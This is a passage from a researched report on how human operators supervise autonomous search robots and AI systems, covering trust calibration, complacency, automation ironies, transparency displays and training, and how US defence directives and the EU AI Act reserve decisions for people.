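In the fog case, the supervisor had lower-resolution pictures than the robot, but presumably knew that a robot can drive through fog and that a tunnel does not end where the fog begins. Supporters of human judgement often have this kind of context in mind. A CSIRO operator gave another example, a pile of large rocks with gaps where a Spot could trap a foot and fall. The robots' map was too coarse to show the danger, but he knew about it from experience.

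People can also change the goal. A search robot that has explored 90% of a floor may keep going into the last corners, while an operator with five minutes left can see that a missed corridor matters more. Near the end of their missions, CSIRO operators pulled robots away from thorough exploration and sent them to the largest unsearched area. Software can misinterpret such changes, as the switcher in Chiou and colleagues' study did when operators slowed down to read a sign.

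An operator may notice that a situation is outside what the software was built for. The CSIRO robots sometimes got stuck outdoors because their software treated open ground as a huge unexplored area. The operators understood at once that there was nothing to explore there. A robot can notice such situations only if someone has given it a way to recognise unfamiliar input, and the methods for that are still unreliable.

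Each of these advantages has a weak point. The operator learns about the place through the robot's sensors, so a sensor fault affects both of them. One CSIRO operator said he could not detect a motor fault directly and learned of it only when he looked at the robot and saw that it had not moved. Another said there were surely places where he would not know enough to protect a robot from danger. Both operators also noticed things late. On course 2, one found out only towards the end that he had missed a whole branch.

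A person can help when the sensor data contains the answer but the software misreads it, as when a detector overlooks a helmet that is visible in the picture. People can still miss what is there, as they did with the remains in New York, which were visible on the screen. If the data does not contain the answer, as when a camera in a dark room produces only noise, a person has no more information than the robot and may just guess with more confidence.

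### When experience turns into good intuition

An operator under time pressure has to rely on quick impressions, so it matters whether those impressions are reliable. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, although Kahneman came from a tradition that studied biases in human judgement and Klein from one that studied how experts decide well in the field. The environment must be regular enough for noticeable cues to go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

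An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players can learn which moves are good because those moves raise the chance of winning, even though a player may still lose the hand. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. In a chaotic environment, an operator who gets a clear result after every decision may still learn nothing useful, or learn a false pattern.

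Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. People without skill often do not know they lack it. An operator's certainty that a corridor is blocked is therefore weak evidence unless the operator has seen many such corridors and learned whether they were in fact blocked.

The conditions do not rule out good judgement in an unmapped place. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* notes that Kahneman and Klein counted firefighting, like medicine, among the fields where intuition can have fairly high validity. A firefighter who enters an unfamiliar building still sees smoke behave much as it did in other buildings. Good judgement in a new place therefore depends on whether the regularities learned elsewhere still hold there.

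The CSIRO operators had close to ideal conditions for learning. Each had done about 100 runs, and in competition the scoring server told the team immediately whether a report was right. One operator said, "I feel like I've seen it all at this point". The layout changed every day, but the robots, the objects and the kinds of obstacle stayed the same. The missions therefore tested expert judgement in a place where only the layout was new.

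A real rescue team gets far less feedback. If an operator sends a robot past a room and nobody searches it later, the operator never learns whether anyone was inside. In New York, nobody knew that the two sets of remains had been missed until firefighters in Florida went through the tapes. Rescuers also attend few collapses, so they may take years to gain the experience that the CSIRO operators gained in two.

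Experts can deliberate when their intuition has nothing to go on. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* argues that the best experts stand out for how they use their time, relying on intuition when it works and deliberating when they have to. It also says more research is needed on how flexible experts are in unfamiliar, changing situations. An operator with three robots and 30 minutes has little time to deliberate, so this flexibility may be hardest to use when it is most needed.

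### What 106 experiments found

The largest body of evidence on combining people and AI comes from outside robotics. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The tasks included classifying images, spotting fake reviews and writing text.

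To compare such different tasks, the researchers used an effect size called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. Zero means no difference, 0.2 is usually considered small, and 0.5 is considered medium.

| Comparison | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
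| Against the better one, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Against the better one, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |
| Against the better one, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Against the better one, in tasks that create content | +0.19 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 41% of the better performer's results, instead of half. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so the average loss is probably real but may be slight. The result for creating content was not statistically different from zero because few experiments covered such tasks.

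Whether people or the AI did better alone made a big difference to how well they did together. In three experiments with the same design, Cabrera and colleagues gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People trying to recognise birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

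The AI's confidence ratings and explanations had no significant effect on the average result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, however, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025 and found that most reported benefits for teams of people and AI. The two reviews need not conflict, since a team can do better than a clinician alone and still do worse than the AI. The healthcare review also found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance instead of patients' outcomes.

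### How far this applies to a search

The meta-analysis does not show that search robots would do better without an operator. In over 95% of its human-AI combinations, the AI made a suggestion and the person made the final decision on the same question. In the CSIRO missions, by contrast, the robots drove, mapped and detected objects while the operator chose priorities and freed robots that got stuck. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

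The review also left out tasks that one side cannot do without the other. An operator cannot drive three robots through a building at once, and the CSIRO robots could not report their finds without someone to check them. The CSIRO test compared its teams only with robots that had less help, so it does not show whether the teams outperformed both the operator alone and the robots alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare familiar and unfamiliar data either. They found that human-AI combinations did better where people were stronger than the AI, so we might expect an operator to help more in an unfamiliar environment, where the software gets worse. That holds only if the operator does not get worse there too, as the example below shows.

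Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors 100 times, and the operator can reverse any choice. In clear conditions the robot is right 90 times. The operator reverses 60% of its wrong choices and 10% of its right ones.

| Conditions | Robot right alone | Mistakes corrected | Right choices spoiled | Right with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| Dusty, operator judges as well as before | 60 | 24 | 6 | 78 |
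| Dusty, operator's view is also worse | 60 | 16 | 18 | 58 |

In clear conditions the operator can tell good choices from bad ones fairly well, but still makes the team worse because the robot makes so few mistakes. With this level of skill, stepping in helps only if the robot is right less than about 86% of the time. In dust, the same skill adds 18 right choices. In the last row, dust has also degraded the operator's view, so they reverse 40% of the wrong choices and 30% of the right ones, and the benefit disappears.

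This may explain why the CSIRO operators gained little in routine missions and a lot in the one that went wrong. A stuck robot is also easy for an operator to judge, because it has obviously stopped. Choosing between two dusty corridors from a poor picture is much harder, and the missions give little evidence of how well operators do it.

### Giving people the chance to learn

The experiments in the meta-analysis may have put people at a disadvantage. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported them. The typical experiment had one session, 30 trials and no practice, and did not tell people whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any conditions with such feedback. Most participants therefore did not meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition, because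 they had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

When people got feedback, the combination of person and AI tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, the combination tended to do worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the researchers estimated an 84% probability that feedback goes with better results. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations alone may persuade people without helping them check whether the AI is right.

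This is a correlation across experiments. None of them gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the better results may have another cause, such as the choice of task. Berger and colleagues looked at three experiments that had published every trial. Participants learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only if they had informative signals to learn from.

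They also warn that feedback helps only when it is accurate and prompt and the task offers useful cues. A search of a damaged building often provides neither prompt feedback nor clear cues, so operators would have to learn beforehand at practice sites where someone knows what is in each room. Practice should include dust, poor radio and robots that fail, because an operator who has only seen the robots succeed will learn not to intervene, even when the robots need help.

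## Why do operators miss the moment to step in, and what helps?

An operator who has learned when robots tend to fail still has to notice a failure as it happens, work out what went wrong and take control. Researchers call the moment a person takes control from a machine a takeover. Operators often take over late or badly, and the best-known explanation is more than 40 years old.

### Bainbridge's ironies

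*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a person stood by for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest ones. In the damaged building, the software drives the robots along the clear corridors, and the operator has to deal with the one wedged under a staircase.

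Operators who mostly monitor automation also lose the practice that would help them take over. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has watched an automatic system for a long time may perform like a beginner. When they first take over, they have extra work because they must correct their own corrections and can't easily tell whether the process is misbehaving or they misjudged their last action. Something is probably already wrong when a person takes over, so Bainbridge argues that the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average at that moment.

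She makes a similar argument about knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. Some people worried at the time that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most investment in training.

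The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and a plant differs from a search robot. Some robot operators, such as the plant workers at Fukushima, had only brief training and so had no skill to lose. But the argument fits the CSIRO operators, who steered by hand for about two minutes in each 30-minute mission. That is too little to stay good at freeing a robot from rubble, so they would have to practise at other times.

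### What goes wrong while the operator watches

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, writes that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a screen on which almost nothing happens for only about half an hour. A 30-minute search just fits within that limit, but a shift spent watching delivery drones is longer. She concluded that automatic alarms with sounds have to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Plants traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

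Another problem is complacency, where an operator stops checking a machine because it seems reliable. It typically appears when people have several things to do. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) attribute it to a combination of a person's own tendency and conditions that favour doing nothing. Inexperience, high workload and a consistently reliable machine all encourage it.

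An operator can become complacent for sensible reasons. Suppose checking a robot's choice of corridor takes 20 seconds, and the robot is wrong once in 100 choices. Finding one mistake then takes 2,000 seconds on average, or about 33 minutes, which is longer than the whole search. The operator has good reason to spend that time on alerts instead.

When dust raises the robot's error rate to one in ten, finding a mistake would take only 200 seconds of checking, but the operator does not know that. If they still check one choice in ten, the robot will make about 100 choices on average, about ten of them wrong, before a check catches a mistake. This is why operators can so easily miss the first failure after a long reliable period.

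Automatic control can make the moment to step in even harder to notice. Bainbridge points out that a control system may keep compensating for a growing fault, so that no trend appears until the fault is beyond control. A robot with a slipping track might correct its steering and look normal on the map until it can no longer stay on course. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, unlike the mapping program that reported no errors while building an almost empty map in a dark room.

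An operator who notices the failure still needs situation awareness to deal with it. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly doesn't have that time and must decide with minimal information. Keeping the operator partly involved may not be enough. Wright and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which a medium level of automation helped people perceive what was happening but did not help them understand it.

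How much this matters depends on how fast things go wrong. If the process can wait several minutes, Bainbridge thinks a person can work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, and she thinks engineers who can't provide one should not build the process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For cases in between, an operator can gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. A tracked robot in an empty corridor belongs to the first group because it can usually stop, but a drone with a few minutes of battery left does not.

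### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve ordinary performance but worsen performance when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped write. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). A task runs in stages from gathering information to acting, and the degree of automation rises when a machine does more of one stage or takes on a later one.

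Few of the experiments had published effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by result, counting results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order.

| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
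|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results were statistically significant and the last fell just short (p = 0.056). More automation lowered workload in six experiments, raised it in two and made no difference in four. The trade-off holds on average, but individual experiments vary a lot.

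In the six experiments that compared a machine that only analyses information with one that recommends or chooses an action, the researchers found an agreement of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. They think that choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation, and they advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a failure would be serious. If they are right, a robot that lists possible detours would leave its operator better prepared than one that picks a detour. The advice is plausible, but the meta-analysis lists manual performance after a breakdown for only two of the six experiments, so the −0.90 seems to come from those two alone.

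The 18 experiments have other limits. Scoring every non-significant difference as a tie can hide real effects in small samples. Most of the participants were students, and none of them had training in which the automation failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, thought the evidence for the lumberjack effect was weak for complex work. They gave expert operators realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and concluded that their data contradicted the effect. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation, the measures and the results were too limited to support that conclusion. The dispute is also about method, because Jamieson and Skraaning hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from laboratory data.

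Other work from complex settings gives their side some support. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, even in disrupted phases, and that performance varied least at the highest level. However, a disruption that the automation can handle differs from a failure of the automation itself. The evidence on partially automated cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier studies that disagree about whether these cars change the driver's workload, and some that recorded many more glances away from the road.

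The student experiments are probably the better guide for a rescue team. Professional plant operators have likely rehearsed failures in a simulator many times, while someone who uses search robots twice a year has not.

### Stepping in too soon

Operators can also take over when the machine would have coped, as the CSIRO operators did when they rolled robots over in a cave. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She thought skill was part of the reason, because people who know they can take over if necessary feel secure, while a job of only monitoring is "very boring but very responsible".

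To avoid both errors, an operator needs calibrated trust. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition in which a person trusts an agent if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving a robot alone for four minutes. Trust is calibrated when reliance matches how reliable the machine is in the current conditions.

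"In the present conditions" is the difficult part. Suppose a robot chooses a corridor 100 times. It makes 80 of those choices in clear air, where it is right 95% of the time, and 20 in dust, where it is right half the time. The operator would be right 80% of the time in both conditions.

| What the operator does | Right in clear air | Right in dust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the robot's choice | 76 | 10 | 86 |
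| Always chooses personally | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Accepts in clear air, chooses in dust | 76 | 16 | 92 |

An operator who knows that the robot is right 86% of the time overall, and therefore always follows it, is right about its average accuracy but still loses six correct choices. To be calibrated, they must notice the dust and know how it affects this robot. The result in the third row also depends on the operator seeing well enough in dust to choose better than the robot, and having time to make 20 decisions.

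Operators also lose trust faster than they regain it. Chiou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Desai and others in which people could switch between two modes of driving a robot. Participants were quicker to leave a mode that had become unreliable than to return to it after it recovered. An operator might therefore keep steering by hand long after a robot has left the dust.

Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* that characteristics of the person (g = 0.49) and of the automation (g = 0.53) both affected trust. There were too few experiments to estimate the effect of the environment, which a team in a changing building would need to know.

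### Displays of the agent's reasoning

One remedy is to show the operator what the agent is doing and why. The best-known scheme for this is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, give its definition of transparency as an agent's ability to make others aware of its goals, actions, reasoning and expectations of future states, which correspond to the parts of situation awareness. The robot at the blocked corridor could display "going to the left stairwell" to show what is happening, "rubble in the main corridor" to show what it means, and "arriving in two minutes, one chance in five that the stairwell is blocked" to show what is likely to happen next and how uncertain that is.

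Wright and colleagues tested how seeing an agent's reasoning affects complacency. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot while looking out for targets. Icons on a map showed possible trouble on the route, and a commander sent messages that confirmed or ruled out activity there. RoboLeader, a software agent that helps one person manage a team of robots, suggested detours, which the participant accepted or rejected. Different groups saw different amounts of its reasoning. Some suggestions were wrong, so the researchers could count how often people accepted a bad detour (complacency) and how often they rejected a good one.

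In the first experiment, people had information about their current route but not about the detour. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons made them less complacent. But when the display added ambiguous information, complacency rose again, performance fell and trust was less well calibrated. In the second experiment, people had information about both routes. Seeing the reasons had little effect on their complacency, but they again performed worse, and decided more quickly, when the display included ambiguous information. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment.

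This is probably because people need a machine's reasons most when they can't judge the situation themselves. A search in an unmapped building resembles the first experiment, so reasons should help there. But the robot bases its reasons and its choices on the same sensor data, so if dust has corrupted its map, it will give a clear but wrong explanation of why the main corridor is blocked.

Wright and colleagues summarise earlier RoboLeader studies in which people felt their workload was lower when they dealt with one agent instead of several robots, but did not always do better with the time this freed. In one study, they finished missions faster but detected no more targets. In another, giving RoboLeader more autonomy did not always improve awareness or performance, and performance sometimes got worse at the highest level.

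Verhagen's (2026) doctoral thesis from Delft, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes transparency, which discloses information, from explanation, which clarifies it. Displays often mix the two. "Left stairwell, 80%" discloses information, and adding that the right stairwell is full of smoke explains it. In simulations, the effect of transparency and explanation on a team depended on how closely the person and the agent had to work together. Verhagen also found early evidence that people who act jointly with an agent calibrate their trust more accurately. The CSIRO operators came to trust their robots by watching them, but working on shared tasks may teach people more than watching does.

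The thesis also presents a firefighting robot called TEAMS. Driving by camera is difficult in smoke, so the robot proposes an intermediate destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself. The operator can judge a short leg more easily than a whole route. Verhagen concludes that the system still needs better software, more refinement with users and training for the people who work with it. The studies paired one person with one agent, so they don't show how an operator would cope with explanations from three agents.

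### Summaries of the surroundings

A display can also describe the robot's surroundings instead of its reasoning. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, people steered a real robot through a mock disaster site in two five-minute runs. The robot could follow a set route alone, and they could take control at any time. Throughout each run, they also had to judge whether pairs of objects were identical. In one run, the screen showed scores from 0 to 1 for radiation, laser scanner noise and signs of human activity, and a warning sounded when a score rose.

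With the scores, people switched between levels of autonomy faster (p = 0.040), had a lower workload (p = 0.007) and trusted their own picture of the situation more (p = 0.031), all statistically significant differences. Their takeovers were not clearly better, though. They found slightly more victims, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10), and their success in reaching the end of the course and their judgements about the objects did not change measurably.

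The study is small, with 16 people, two of whom the researchers excluded. One of the two never used the autonomous mode and said she had "zero trust in any robot system". It would have been interesting to see how an operator like her responded to the scores. The researchers tested twelve measures without correcting for the number of tests, since the study was exploratory. Under the strictest common correction, a result would need a p-value below about 0.004, and none has one. The researchers had also advised people to take control when the situation changed, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the warning sound, so a plain alarm might have worked as well.

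People with little trust in the system mostly let the robot drive itself when they had no scores, but mostly drove it by hand when they had scores. Better information about the environment may therefore make distrustful operators more willing to intervene. Whether this helps depends on how well the robot would have driven.

### Help that arrives at the worst moment

Some remedies use up attention just when the operator has least to spare. If dust stops all three search robots in the same minute and each displays an explanation that takes 15 seconds to read, the operator spends 45 seconds reading before acting.

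Scali and Macredie argue that time pressure and a growing number of things to keep track of limit how transparent an agent can be, because people can take in only so much in the time they have. When the agent has to compress its message or leave something out, they propose that it switch to a more abstract description. A navigator, for example, might give the exact position of only the next stop and describe where most of the stops lie. For the search robots, one message saying that all three had stopped in dust on the second floor could replace three explanations. The operator loses detail, however, and must have practised with both kinds of description beforehand. They offered this as a hypothesis for later experiments.

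Advice can also add work if the operator does not rely on it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer aid because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She adds that if an operator has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that a person can follow, even if a faster method exists. A rescue team might accept a slower planner for that reason, though not one that uses up much of the 30 minutes.

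Alarms are cheaper, but they have to be short. In the study of semantic scores, some people waited for the three-second warning to finish before taking control. The researchers suggested vibrating the joystick instead, which would leave sight and hearing free, as the vibrating vest did for people monitoring vehicles. Alarms also multiply, and Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators.

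### How much practice helps

Training has the advantage of taking up the operator's time before the mission rather than during it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

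Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, measured how practice affects people who switch a robot between manual and autonomous driving. Twenty people took a simulated robot through a search course and back five times. For half of them, only the operator could change the autonomy level, while the other half worked with the mixed-initiative switcher from the earlier Birmingham experiments. In each run, noise disrupted the robot's laser for 30 seconds, and the operator had to compare pairs of objects for another 30 seconds. Before starting, everyone had 20 to 25 minutes of training and had to finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision.

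| Average per run | First run | Fifth run | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course time, operator initiative | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| Course time, mixed initiative | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |
| Changes of level, operator initiative | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Changes of level, mixed initiative | 6.0 | 3.7 | 5 |

Both groups finished about ten seconds faster by the fifth run, a significant gain that closed between half and three-fifths of the gap to the expert. They were still improving after an hour and a quarter. The groups did not differ significantly, which strengthens the suspicion that practice explained some of mixed initiative's earlier lead.

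People also changed the level of autonomy less often as they practised, but the drop was significant only for mixed initiative, and only in a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. The expert, who was one of the experimenters, intervened significantly more often than the practised mixed-initiative group and let the robot drive itself 59% of the time, compared with their 77%, yet was faster and had no collisions. One person is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea of calibrated trust better than a simple rule to intervene less.

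The experiment did not test surprise. Unlike an operator who has watched a robot succeed for 25 minutes, participants knew that the laser would fail and that the second task would come, though not when. The results show that practice improves planned handovers. Training for unexpected failures would probably have to include failures that trainees don't know about in advance.

### Does personality matter?

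The study of trust by Chiou and colleagues used data from the same 20 people. It also measured their locus of control, the degree to which people believe that their own actions, rather than luck, fate or powerful people, determine what happens to them. Operators with a strongly internal locus, who credit their own efforts, might be reluctant to hand over control. In one earlier study that the researchers cite, such people took longer to steer a robot through an obstacle course with shared control. In another, they gave the most commands and often clashed with the software.

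Among the ten operators who had sole control over the level of autonomy, those with a more internal locus of control trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.67). There was no such link among the ten who worked with the mixed-initiative switcher. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people who feel solely responsible must choose to give up control before they can learn that the robot is reliable, while those using the switcher get that experience without having to choose it. Locus of control was not linked to slower runs, more changes of level or less use of autonomy in either group.

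This is weak evidence for choosing operators by personality. Sixteen participants had a strongly internal locus of control, four were average and none had an external one. With ten people in each group and many correlations tested, one or two could easily appear by chance. The researchers expect that professional robot operators would also score high on internal control, so a test might not distinguish between candidates.

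How well people understood the robot seems more promising than their personality. In the mixed-initiative group, those who felt that they and the robot understood each other's intentions intervened less often (−0.66) and finished faster (−0.72). These data don't show whether understanding produced the better runs or good runs made people feel they understood the robot. But a team can teach people how a robot works more easily than it can change their personality.

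Trust ratings are a poor measure of whether the teaching has worked. In the mixed-initiative group, average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5 over the five runs, even though its laser failed for 30 seconds in every run. A score so close to the maximum does not show whether people relied on the robot less during the failures.

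## Which decisions do rules reserve for people?

Practice can make an operator better at stepping in, but many rules require a person to take part in the decision however skilled that person is. Lawmakers have two reasons for this. One is that a person may improve the result, which researchers can test by comparing results with and without one. The other is that somebody should have to answer for it if something goes wrong, since a court can question and punish a person but not a program.

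Suppose the rescue team has ten minutes left in the damaged building and must decide whether to give up on the second floor. Software that has tracked every room might estimate the chance of finding a survivor better than a tired person could. The victims' families may still reasonably expect a rescue leader to make that decision and explain it to them.

Responsibility can therefore justify keeping a person even when the person does not improve the result. In the earlier example of 100 corridor choices in clear conditions, keeping the operator for this reason means accepting three more mistakes.

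To improve results, an operator has to judge better than the machine in the cases where they overrule it. To be fairly held responsible for harm, they must have had enough knowledge and power to prevent it. An operator who approves whatever appears on the screen because they have no time to do anything else meets neither requirement.

### Human judgement over the use of force

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to unarmed machines, such as military search robots.

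The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticised the 2023 revision for leaving such ambiguities in place. CNAS (2023), a think tank, noted that the sentence had not changed since the previous version and that it is central to the US position in talks at the United Nations.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive does not require a "human in the loop" who approves each attack, though many people assume it does. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The human judgement may therefore come earlier, in the choice of where, when and against what to use the weapon. This position is coherent, but activating a weapon over a town leaves more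 undecided than activating it for an hour over an empty stretch of sea, where the commander has settled most of what matters in advance.

The directive is more specific about the operator's display. It must be easy for trained operators to understand and show which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must keep to the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. Getting more input requires a working radio link and an operator with time to answer, as with the level 5 robot at the blocked corridor.

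The directive sets no limits on the operator's workload, the time available for each decision or the number of weapons per person. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks and target only equipment, such as incoming missiles. The exemption is reasonable because a person aiming by hand would be too slow, but supervisors also have the least time to supervise during these attacks.

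A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of it for urgent military need.

### A rule under revision

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The president signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon was still working on the revision later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report.

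The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It also holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable for protecting civil liberties when they use AI. It therefore covers both reasons for involving people, but it gives no way to measure whether a particular person can monitor a particular system.

Other documents point towards less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. According to the doctrine, systems in which a person starts each action will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is a stronger promise than the directive makes, but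 an official's statement is easier to withdraw.

International rules might not require a person to verify targets picked by AI before a strike. The United States and Russia secured the removal of that requirement from a draft text at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. The talks had not yet produced a binding treaty.

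There is also some evidence on how closely military projects follow existing guidance. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Officials from four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which are guidance and separate from the directive. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, so staff are unlikely to gain the missing knowledge soon.

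RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for US Army Futures Command, examines the difficulties the Army might face in pairing soldiers with AI. It warns that civilian experience will need a lot of adaptation to military settings. It also describes the unspoken knowledge in a good unit, where soldiers recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and gait, and a good staff absorbs its commander's style over time. The clear display of system status that the directive requires gives soldiers a small part of that familiarity. They would probably need long practice with a machine to know it as well, and a software update could invalidate some of what they had learned.

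### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act excludes military uses and covers many civilian ones. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in policing, hiring and the dispatch of emergency services. Designers must build them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
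- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in summer 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

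Article 14 comes closer than the US directive to describing what a competent overseer does, and it is unusual in naming over-reliance as a danger. But knowing about the danger may not protect overseers much. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions do not prevent people from relying too much on automated advice.

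The article sets no maximum workload, no minimum time per decision and no limit on the number of systems per person. Its only number applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt. An operator with five minutes for the roughly 109 alerts from the sensitive detector in the damaged building would have less than three seconds for each, but could still override any alert and stop any robot, as the article requires. A court might well decide that this was not effective oversight, but it would have to work out the threshold itself.

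### Remote assistance for driverless cars

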